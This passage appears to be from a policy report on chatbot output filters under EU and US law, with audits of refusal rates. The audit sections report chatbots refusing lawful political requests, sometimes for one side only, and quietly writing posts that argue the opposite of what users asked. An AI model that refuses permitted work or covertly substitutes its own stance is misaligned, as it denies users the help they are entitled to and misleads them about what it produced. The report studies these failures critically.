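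The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission's list gave ChatGPT 159.1 million, a number OpenAI supplied. Bing had 119 million and Google Search had 364 million. ChatGPT's figure covers only people who use its search function. It has since risen to an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

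Article 14(4) was already relevant before the designation. The European Commission says that ChatGPT was already subject to the general rules for search engines, and *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) dates this treatment to 2024. For content filters, the main change is that OpenAI must look at harm across the whole service and answer for it through risk reports and audits. Since freedom of expression is a fundamental right, a filter that regularly blocks lawful political questions should count as a risk too.

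It is much less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, relaying a Politico report, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should now apply when a user asks who the candidates are, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. On this view, the designation probably doesn't cover the tenant's flyer either, because writing it requires no search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation could reach further. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which they argue may include the chat function. The Commission also says it can now investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves room for their argument without accepting it. They mention Snapchat as a precedent for the narrower view, since the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging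 service.

A line between search and chat would be hard to apply to filters. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT decides when a question requires the web. Suppose someone asks which government ministers have criminal convictions. If ChatGPT searches for the answer, the DSA applies. If it answers from its training data, it is unclear whether the DSA applies, and if a filter blocks the question first, no search takes place. OpenAI could then reduce its duties by refusing questions before a search takes place. The Commission would do better to ask whether the user made the kind of request that people take to a search engine, regardless of how the software handled it.

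### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary at all

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The case for including ChatGPT relies on the phrase about format. Six months before the designation, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should interpret the definition by function and include services that combine what they find into an answer. The Commission took a similar approach, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest the label.

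Critics put more weight on the word "intermediary". Bassini explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that intermediaries are supposed to be essentially neutral towards other people's content. A search engine links to an article about the mayor, whereas ChatGPT writes new text, which may include a false accusation that appears in no article. Barata accepted that some features of ChatGPT are search, but wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers started with a search.

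Both sides have a point, because ChatGPT does different things at different times. An answer that summarises five linked news stories is close enough to search. The tenant's flyer isn't a search result in any ordinary sense, and calling it one because ChatGPT can also search the web stretches the definition too far.

The label also affects who is liable for unlawful content. Intermediaries that store users' posts generally have a "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for illegal material if they act once they know about it. Stan argues that if the Commission had instead called ChatGPT a "very large online platform", the category for social networks and marketplaces, it would have implied that the model's output is third-party content, and so would have given OpenAI that protection. With the search label, the Commission could impose risk duties without treating ChatGPT's answers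 as third-party content.

Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), by Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, recommends openly accepting a bargain in which generative AI providers take on the DSA's risk duties in return for more lenient liability rules. Bassini and Palumbo admit that AI output doesn't fit the idea of third-party content well, since the user contributes only the prompt.

The bargain helps freedom of expression, because a provider that is automatically liable for every false statement has a strong reason to block all flyers about mayors, true or false. But safe harbour normally depends on someone reporting illegal content so the company can remove it. If a chatbot defames the mayor in a private conversation, the mayor may never find out, and the user may have printed five hundred flyers before anyone complains. Lenient liability would therefore need to come with a duty to stop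 the model from repeating the accusation, which again requires a filter.

### The gap that Grok exposed

On 26 January 2026, according to PPC Land, the Commission began investigating Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, over the spread of illegal content it had generated. The investigation also covers X's recommender systems. The Commission could act because X was already a designated platform. Bassini and Palumbo, who wrote after the investigation began, point out that the DSA gave the Commission clear power over X but not necessarily over Grok itself. If the same model had produced the same illegal picture in a separate app, the Commission might have had no power under the DSA to intervene.

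They call this result paradoxical, which seems right, because the person in the picture is no better off when the image comes from a separate app. Before ChatGPT's designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion "would have been different" if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

ChatGPT's designation narrows the gap, because it shows that a chatbot that isn't part of a social network can enter the strictest tier if enough people search with it. An image generator that cannot search the web would still not qualify as a search engine, no matter how many people used it. A chatbot with a search function but fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU would have only the general duties.

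### Systemic risks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a chatbot is an intermediary. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

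The AI Act's duty differs from the DSA's mainly in where it applies. Bassini and Palumbo explain that the AI Act applies to the model before anyone builds it into a product, while the DSA applies to the service that people use. In their example of a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, the company can test the model with prompts about suicide and improve its safety filters, but some protection has to be built into the product, such as an on-screen warning or a way to contact emergency services. The AI Act's duty may lead a company to anticipate these problems without making it responsible for the whole product. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act can therefore cover the model behind a chatbot with no search function, if the model is capable enough.

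The main free-speech objection is that the definition of systemic risk is too vague. A provider can understand a duty to prevent help with biological weapons, but can hardly know how many one-sided answers about immigration would harm "society as a whole". The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A dangerous answer may also be reported in the newspapers, while hardly anyone hears about a flyer that a chatbot refused to write. A cautious provider will therefore tend to block too much.

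This is a good argument about incentives, but the Act also gives providers an argument against over-blocking. Fundamental rights include freedom of expression, so a model that refuses lawful political requests across Europe could create the kind of risk that a provider must reduce. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duty more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights. The objection is therefore weak for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is strongest for manipulation, because an assessor may struggle to distinguish a manipulative political message from a persuasive one.

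In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The changes would mainly delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems and would leave in place the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A clearer definition of systemic risk would help, as would requiring providers to measure how often their filters block harmless content as well as how often their systems give dangerous answers. At present, a provider can show that it has reduced risk by pointing to everything its filter blocked, including harmless content.

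## When a filter is a justified restriction on expression

The usual European test for whether a restriction on expression is justified comes from Article 10(2) of the Convention. As the Council of Europe summarises it, the restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims the article lists and be necessary in a democratic society. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets a similar test and adds that a limit must leave the essence of the right intact. A private company that filters by its own choice doesn't strictly have to pass either test. But the DSA already requires intermediaries to restrict content proportionately, and a designer who wants to know whether a filter is defensible can ask the same questions as a court.

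### The test as a designer would apply it

Suppose a provider worries that its chatbot will write defamatory flyers, and drafts a rule: no flyers that attack public officials.

The rule must be clear and easy to find. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights required that people be able to look up a restriction and reasonably foresee what it means for them. A rule against "attacks" on a mayor fails this test because the word could cover an insult, an accusation of lying or a list of the mayor's votes. A restriction that exists only in a model's training also fails, because nobody can look it up. Providers can still keep some details secret. Users should know that a provider blocks instructions for making nerve agents, but they don't need to know the classifier score that triggers the block.

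The rule also needs a legitimate aim. The aims in Article 10(2) include national security, public safety, preventing crime, and protecting health or other people's reputation and rights. They cover protecting the mayor from false accusations, but not shielding the mayor from criticism or the company from embarrassing news coverage. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, so commercial reasons have some weight. They may be enough to justify a homework assistant that avoids elections, but they seem weak when a general-purpose chatbot refuses political speech.

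Suitability means that the filter helps to achieve its aim. A filter that blocks the word "lied" would let through the worse accusation "took bribes" and would block a flyer about a lie a mayor has admitted. Most filters pass this step because they only have to contribute something. A filter contributes nothing if it refuses to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix when the bottles carry the same warning.

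The next step is to ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. The chatbot could ask what evidence the tenant has, or write the flyer and mention that false accusations can lead to a lawsuit. If either measure prevents as much defamation as blocking every critical flyer, the block is not justified.

Finally, a filter has to strike a fair balance between what it protects and the expression it restricts. Perhaps the only way to block every defamatory flyer is to block every flyer about an official. That would pass the previous step, because nothing milder works as well, but it would deprive everyone in town of help with political speech to spare the mayor an occasional falsehood. The provider should accept some defamatory flyers. A filter for child sexual abuse material does strike a fair balance, because the harm is extreme and the filter blocks hardly any lawful expression.

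### How the Court of Justice applied it to upload filters

In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the leading EU ruling on automatic filters, the Court of Justice upheld Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive. In practice, Article 17 makes large sharing platforms filter uploads and stop removed works from being uploaded again. The Court upheld it even though checking uploads before publication restricts an important way of sharing information.

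Poland argued that it would be enough for platforms to seek licences and remove infringing works after a complaint. The Court agreed that this would restrict expression less, but held that it would also protect copyright less effectively. The directive therefore passed the test for less restrictive means, and the outcome depended on its safeguards.

The most important safeguard is that the directive requires platforms to ensure lawful uploads stay available, but only to make their best efforts to stop infringing ones. Users can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, caricature, parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell them so. Rightholders must supply the relevant information before a platform has to block a work. The directive also rules out general monitoring, which the Court took to mean that platforms cannot be required to block content if they would have to make their own legal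 assessment to know it is unlawful. Users whose uploads are blocked or removed can complain to the platform, where a human must review the decision, and can then go to an out-of-court body or a judge.

The Court also repeated a warning from two earlier Belgian cases, *Scarlet Extended* and *SABAM v. Netlog*, that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content and so could block lawful communications. Such a filter is suspect even if its aim is good, because it can block the speech of people who have done nothing wrong. The Court did not set an acceptable error rate, but its adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, thought platforms should not use automatic filters for types of work where current technology produces a significant share of false positives.

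### From uploads to outputs

Unlike an uploader with a finished video, a chatbot user has only a request, and nobody has yet expressed what a blocked output would have contained. One might therefore conclude that the ruling is not relevant to blocked outputs.

But blocked uploads haven't reached the public either, and Article 11 of the Charter protects receiving information as well as imparting it. A tenant who dictates a flyer has also already expressed its message, if only to the chatbot. The more important difference is that an uploader still has the blocked parody and can show it to a complaint handler or post it elsewhere, whereas a chatbot user may never see the blocked text and so be unable to prove that it was lawful. A complaints procedure like the one in the directive would therefore work only if the provider kept a copy of the blocked output.

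De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argues in *From Upload to Output Filters* that output filters are worse than upload filters. Whether a copy is a lawful parody or quotation depends on how someone uses it, and an output filter acts before there is any use to assess. This is true, but a chatbot, unlike an upload filter, can ask what the text is for. Some users will lie, but a provider that asks can at least help those with a good reason.

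De Cock adds that outputs are private unless the user shares them, so there is less reason to block them in advance. This argument applies to content such as song lyrics, where a private copy does little damage, but not to content such as instructions for a nerve agent, which are dangerous as soon as one person has them.

*Poland* therefore carries over fairly well to a law that leaves providers no realistic choice but to filter outputs. It carries over less well to filters that providers choose for themselves, because a court would have no legislative act to review. A court could still use the ruling as a guide to proportionate filtering.

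### Prior restraint and other ways to speak

Courts have long distrusted measures that stop speech before publication more than those that punish it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The European Court of Human Rights permits such prior restraints, but said in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) that they call for "the most careful scrutiny".

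The reasons for this distrust apply to output filters too. The public cannot judge words it never sees, and a censor who fears blame for letting something through has little to lose by stopping it. Delay can be as bad as a ban, for example when a flyer for a protest is held up until the protest is over. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a film censorship board to operate only if it went to court promptly and proved that the film lacked constitutional protection. Chatbot providers do not go to court when they block a paragraph, so a law requiring them to block broad categories of text would be open to much the same objection as the Maryland board.

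The usual reply is that the user can speak by other means. The tenant can still open a word processor, whereas the publisher in *Near* could not publish the paper at all. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office uses this reply in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) to defend a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The memorandum cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, in which the challengers to a federal ban on breaking copy protection gave the example of a teacher who wanted to extract a film clip for a lesson. The court answered that the teacher could play the DVD and fast-forward.

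The strength of the argument that users have other means of expression depends on the user and the request. It works for someone who can write a hundred-word flyer unaided, but less well for people who write in a second language or have a disability. It doesn't work for someone who wanted information rather than a draft. It is also much stronger for one company's filter than for a statute, because a user refused by one chatbot can try another, but a statute may bind them all. The existence of other means should therefore count as one factor in the fair balance, since it reduces the burden of a block, but the provider or the state must still meet the rest of the test.

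### A worked example with a million outputs

A filter that seems accurate can still block mostly lawful outputs. In a hypothetical example, a product generates 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its filter blocks 95% of the unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. It therefore blocks 950 unlawful outputs and 9,990 lawful ones, so fewer than one in eleven blocked outputs is unlawful.

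Suppose the provider adds a second check, perhaps a slower model that reads the whole conversation, for only the 10,940 outputs that the filter blocked. It upholds 98% of the correct blocks and reverses 90% of the wrong ones, which leaves 931 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones. The second check therefore releases 8,991 lawful outputs and lets through 19 more unlawful ones, or about 473 lawful outputs for each unlawful one.

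Strictly speaking, the filter on its own still does not fail the step on less restrictive means. American courts accept a less restrictive alternative under their strictest test only if it is "at least as effective", and the Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it rejected Poland's alternative. A provider could argue that the second check is less effective because of those 19 outputs.

The solution is to lower the filter's threshold so that it blocks more outputs. Suppose the lower threshold catches 97% of unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of lawful ones. On its own, this would be a very bad filter, wrongly blocking 19,980 lawful outputs. But if the second check works as well on the additional blocks as on the others, the two together stop slightly more unlawful content than the original filter and make a fifth as many wrong blocks.

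| Set-up | Unlawful outputs blocked | Unlawful outputs let through | Lawful outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Filter and second check | 931 | 69 | 999 |
| Wider filter and second check | 951 | 49 | 1,998 |

A provider that only compared thresholds for a single filter would miss the option of reviewing what the filter blocks. The provider should therefore show both that the filter has the best available threshold and that it looked for a reasonable way to review the blocks. If it decided against review, it should show that the cost or delay would be too great.

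The choice between the last two rows is a question of fair balance. Letting through 20 more unlawful outputs matters a great deal if they are sexual images of children but hardly matters if they are song lyrics, in which case the provider should block as few lawful outputs as possible. Real error rates have to come from audits of deployed models, and a total of 999 wrong blocks would not show whether most of them fall on one group of users.

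### Blocks, partial answers, warnings and added context

The example covers only blocking or releasing an output, but a provider can also give part of the answer, give all of it with a warning, or add context that helps the user judge it. Each of these is a less restrictive alternative to blocking, provided it deals with the danger.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe-completions, the method it introduced with GPT-5, explains how a company can train a model to prefer partial answers to refusals. In the final stage of training, OpenAI scored each answer for helpfulness and for safety and multiplied the two scores, so a completely unsafe answer scored 0 however helpful it was, and a safe but useless answer also scored low. For the question about igniting a firework display, again with invented numbers, full instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a product of 0. A bare refusal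 might score 0.1 and 1, for a product of 0.1. A general explanation of electric igniters, with advice to consult the manufacturer and a licensed professional, might score 0.6 and 1, for a product of 0.6.

Besides comparing GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods. Safe-completions made models both safer and more helpful, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. This is important evidence on whether a less restrictive means exists, because a provider that still refuses all such questions can no longer assume that refusing is the safest option. But OpenAI scored the answers against its own safety policy, so the results show that a model can help more within that policy but not whether the policy itself forbids too much.

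Partial answers also have a weakness, because the multiplication does not by itself reward a model for disclosing what it left out. That reward depends on how the graders score helpfulness. If the user isn't told about the omission, the partial answer becomes a redirection. Some requests, such as one for a sexual image of a child, can't acceptably be answered even in part, so the provider has to block them.

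A warning leaves the user with the whole answer, so it suits risks that fall mainly on the user, such as those of a five-day fast, but it won't stop someone who wants to poison a neighbour. Added context suits disputed claims. The chatbot could write the tenant's flyer and mention, beside the draft, that the local newspapers disagree about what the mayor promised. It shouldn't put that sentence in the flyer, because the tenant would be handing out the provider's opinion along with their own.

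OpenAI has since distinguished more between users by vetting "trusted defenders". This restricts expression less than withholding the details from everyone would. But a student or hobbyist who can't pass the vetting gets only the partial answer, so the vetting rules need a justification too.

### Copyright filters under the EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on copyright. The code's second draft asked companies to make their best efforts to prevent "overfitting", which happens when a model sticks too closely to its training data. The aim was to stop products built on the model from generating output "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. De Cock thought this could amount to requiring output filters and wanted the measure deleted.

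The objection to "recognizably similar" was right. A text can resemble a protected work by coincidence, because of how the user worded the prompt, or because it is a parody, which has to resemble its target to work. De Cock also feared that filters would start to block anything "in the style of" an author. Copyright doesn't protect style, so such a filter would be unjustified without any need to weigh copyright against freedom of expression.

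The final code is narrower. Companies that sign it commit to adopting appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. A filter that compares answers with known books and stops long verbatim passages from a recent novel would probably pass the test, because the rule is easy to state and the chatbot can still offer a summary or a short quotation. The provider could restrict expression even less by removing duplicate copies from the training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise a text.

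De Cock goes further and argues that policymakers should reject copyright output filters altogether, since existing law already applies if the user publishes the result. That would be the least restrictive solution, but it assumes that infringement is mainly the user's responsibility. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. A provider facing this kind of liability will filter whether or not a code requires it.

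That makes the safeguards in *Poland* more relevant, and the code's safeguards are weaker than the directive's. The code has no equivalent of the duty to keep lawful content available. It requires a complaints mechanism for rightholders, but no comparable procedure for someone whose parody the filter has blocked.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law goes further than the code because it makes providers pay whenever their safeguards fail. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to let users "nudify" an image, which means producing a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows an "intimate part" not visible in the original. Tools that require substantial skill from the user are exempt. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person in the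 picture can also sue. Liability doesn't depend on whether that person objected, whether the provider knew or whether anyone shared the picture.

Minnesota lawmakers passed a ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment.

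Minnesota has extensive evidence of harm. Three women told legislators that a man they had known and trusted had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. The Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Minnesota argues that the injury occurs when the tool creates the picture, so laws against sharing it come too late. Those laws also depend on someone finding the picture and identifying who made it, and more than half of victims don't know who did. According to its own figures for 2026, xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. This supports the state's case because it suggests that punishing users had not solved the problem.

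Minnesota also claims that it is regulating a tool and not speech, much as a state might ban lock picks. This is less convincing, because a lock pick is the same object whatever it opens, while nobody can tell whether an image generator has broken this law without looking at the picture it made.

The main objection is overbreadth, meaning that a law aimed at unprotected speech also covers a substantial amount of protected speech. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) explains that the definition of "intimate part" comes from the state's criminal code and includes the buttocks, the breast and the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to be shown in a bikini. xAI's other examples are images of shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, and political parody.

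Minnesota's Attorney General's Office answers each of these objections. It argues that a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo is in a different position from a clothed person whom software puts in one, and that people who want a nude picture of themselves can take one. It also argues that parody is exempt because the ban covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe, and that anyone who wants a picture of a shirtless politician can make one in Photoshop. The parody argument works only if the picture looks fake. A photorealistic picture of a shirtless governor wrestling a bear is plainly a joke, but a reasonable viewer might still believe that the chest is his.

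Under the designer's test, the law has a legitimate aim, which xAI concedes, and it seems suitable. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI changed Grok in the state after the law took effect. It is harder to show that no less restrictive law would achieve the same aim. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing intimate pictures partly because it required intent and a lack of consent, and exempted speech such as journalism. The new law has none of these limits.

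A ban with no exception for consent is defensible, partly because software can't tell whether the person in a photograph agreed, so an exception would be hard to enforce. Filters were suspect in *Poland* because of the same inability to separate lawful from unlawful content, but here the lawful pictures affected are few, and the people in them usually have another way to make them. Neither point holds for pictures of people in bikinis or with bare chests. A ban limited to nudity and sexual acts would address nearly all of the harm the state describes and still allow holiday pictures.

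The law's other serious flaw is that it has no safe harbour for providers that try to comply. In the invented example, if each missed output counts as one violation, the 50 misses with the filter alone could cost the provider $25 million. Adding the second check raises the misses to 69 and the maximum penalty to $34.5 million, and the provider gets no legal benefit for the thousands of lawful outputs the check saves. The provider therefore has a financial incentive to remove the check. Protecting companies whose filters pass an independent test would reduce that incentive without helping an app that exists to undress people.

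xAI could still lose. Because it is attacking the whole law before anyone has enforced it, it has to show that the unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with the legitimate ones, and most nudified pictures are probably abusive. It is also awkward for xAI to defend its users' right to make pictures when its own rules forbid many of them. The law professor Jeff Kosseff told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had for its law on deceptive election content, much of which a court blocked in 2025, because that law affected political speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no side on whether to suspend the ban.

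On 4 September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He left the constitutional questions, which he called "complex", for later in the case (MPR News, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The judges may have thought the ban too broad, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

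## How much lawful expression current systems refuse or redirect

The worked example of a million outputs used invented error rates. Outsiders cannot see how many harmless requests a commercial chatbot blocks, so auditors send it lawful requests of their own and count the refusals. Their results suggest that chatbots refuse fewer political requests than they did in early 2024. But some models write something other than what the user asked for, and few audits measure this accurately.

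### Six chatbots in 2024

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) tested six chatbots for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for freedom of expression. Each chatbot got the same 28 prompts once, through its public website. Ten prompts asked for the arguments behind a controversial view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. The topics included abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory.

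Cohere's chatbot, Coral, often argued the opposite of what the prompt requested or made no sense, so the two researchers left it out of the count. The other five refused 41% of the prompts on average, from 7% for AI21 Labs' chatbot to 64% for Claude. They refused 6% of the requests for arguments but 61% of the requests for posts, and Claude wrote none of the 18 posts it was asked for.

The refusals were also lopsided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post defending transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, and none wrote one opposing it, although 69% of Americans in a 2023 poll thought athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender. The abortion results followed the same pattern. A provider might reasonably refuse both sides to keep its product from flooding Facebook with political posts, but that aim wouldn't justify refusing only one.

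ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which developers use to check text against the company's policies, flagged only one of the 28. This suggests over-blocking but does not prove it, because the endpoint checks for content such as violence and hate and would not flag a false claim about a laboratory.

The test was small, and its authors chose the topics themselves. They also applied a loose standard for what counted as an answer. When they asked Pi, Inflection's chatbot, why some people want to exclude transgender women from women's tournaments, it used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to explain why they were wrong, and the authors counted this as an answer. All the models tested are now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful as a starting point.

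### Fewer refusals in 2025

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*, giving 64 prompts to each of eight newer models. The models refused about 17% of the prompts on average. xAI's Grok 4 refused none, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 each refused 5%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 47%.

Refusal rates fell for all three companies that appear in both tests: from 64% to 27% for Anthropic, from 54% to 9% for Google and from 29% to 20% for OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the later test had more prompts and used the models' programming interfaces instead of their websites. A check of 12 prompts per model found no significant difference between the two routes. If both sets of prompts had been random samples, chance could easily explain OpenAI's drop, but not the larger drops for Anthropic and Google.

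The models still refused requests for posts more often than requests for arguments. GPT-5 supplied arguments every time but refused 32% of the posts, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of them. Only the models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba ever refused to set out arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

These figures include some redirection, since the researchers counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal. They don't show how much.

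### Posts that argue the opposite

Greene and Shapiro (2025), two Princeton researchers, looked for redirection directly in a companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*. To avoid choosing the topics themselves, they collected headlines from 30 US news sources, from the *New York Times* to Infowars, over nearly three weeks in June 2025 and drew 50 at random. Language models turned each headline into simple opinion questions, such as whether Trump's tariffs could lead to long-term economic instability in Europe. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving 264 questions.

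For each question, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each had to write an answer arguing yes, an answer arguing no, and a social media post for each side, for a total of 1,056 responses per model. GPT-4o then classified every response by the side it took.

None of the models Greene and Shapiro tested refused a request, and their direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time. But when asked for a post arguing no, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each argued yes 22% of the time. When asked to argue yes, GPT-4o argued no in 11% of posts and DeepSeek in 13%. Gemini and Grok rarely switched sides. Asked for a post against preserving $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, Gemini called for an end to the "taxpayer handout", while DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

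Anyone who reads that post will see that it argues the wrong way, but a business customer whose software orders hundreds of posts overnight may not read them, and would get no error message. Auditors can use a simple program to search answers for "I can't help with that", but to find redirection someone has to compare each answer with the request. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) points out that a model can refuse nothing, steer its answers as far as possible and still pass a test that only counts refusals.

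Using a model as the judge can also distort the measured redirection rate. Greene and Shapiro checked GPT-4o's judgments against human coders and found them 89% accurate. If GPT-4o misjudged 11% of posts whichever side they took, a model that redirected 14% of its posts would appear to redirect 22%. In every 100 posts, GPT-4o would correctly count about 12.5 of the 14 redirected posts and wrongly count about 9.5 of the other 86.

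However, the errors can't be spread that evenly, because the same judge found only 3% redirection in the posts for which Gemini had to argue no, and a uniform error rate of 11% would have produced a figure of at least 11%. The errors must be concentrated in certain kinds of post, perhaps the vaguer ones. Without separate accuracy figures for each model and type of response, nobody can say how far to correct the 22%. GPT-4o was also judging its own posts.

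Some of the redirection may not come from filtering. The prompt told the models to find the arguments for a no answer and then write a confident post that didn't repeat the question, and it could contain several questions at once, so a model could lose track. GPT-4o and DeepSeek nearly always argued no correctly when asked for a direct answer, which supports this explanation, because a filter triggered by the opinion should have interfered there too. But confusion doesn't explain why DeepSeek, asked to accuse China of destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile fuel materials, wrote that China "adheres strictly to international laws and norms". The 22% is best understood as the rate at which these two models failed to write what was requested, and filtering caused an unknown share of those failures.

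### Monitoring the same pages for changes

A single audit can't show whether a company has changed its filter since. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which repeats the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, and 20 came from research on Chinese censorship. The system sends each page to a model with the instruction "repeat after me" and records whether the model complies. Since Wikipedia articles are lawful and fairly neutral, the models should refuse very few.

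In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China, where it refused about 31% of the pages, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

Most of the large difference between the two OpenAI models comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused a little over 1%. Length may also not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

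AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had at most about ten pages, so the rise may represent only four pages. GPT-5 showed no such increase.

In the first week of September, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat two pages about abortion. Its response described one of them, on medical abortion, as containing "detailed medical instructions or dosages". In the same week, the Texas legislature passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards. To check whether the rise was due to chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times, and it never complied. It repeated an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", all 100 times. They concluded that refusals had probably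 increased, but they had no set of 100 runs from August for comparison and could only speculate about the reason.

The test has two other limits. Few people need a chatbot to repeat text from Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to someone who wants help writing a leaflet about abortion. AI Watchman also counts only open refusals. When Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek a text about Taiwan to repeat, it sometimes produced a different one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which was not counted as a refusal.

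### Flyers and limericks about governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta provided the Board's funding through a trust that the company does not control.

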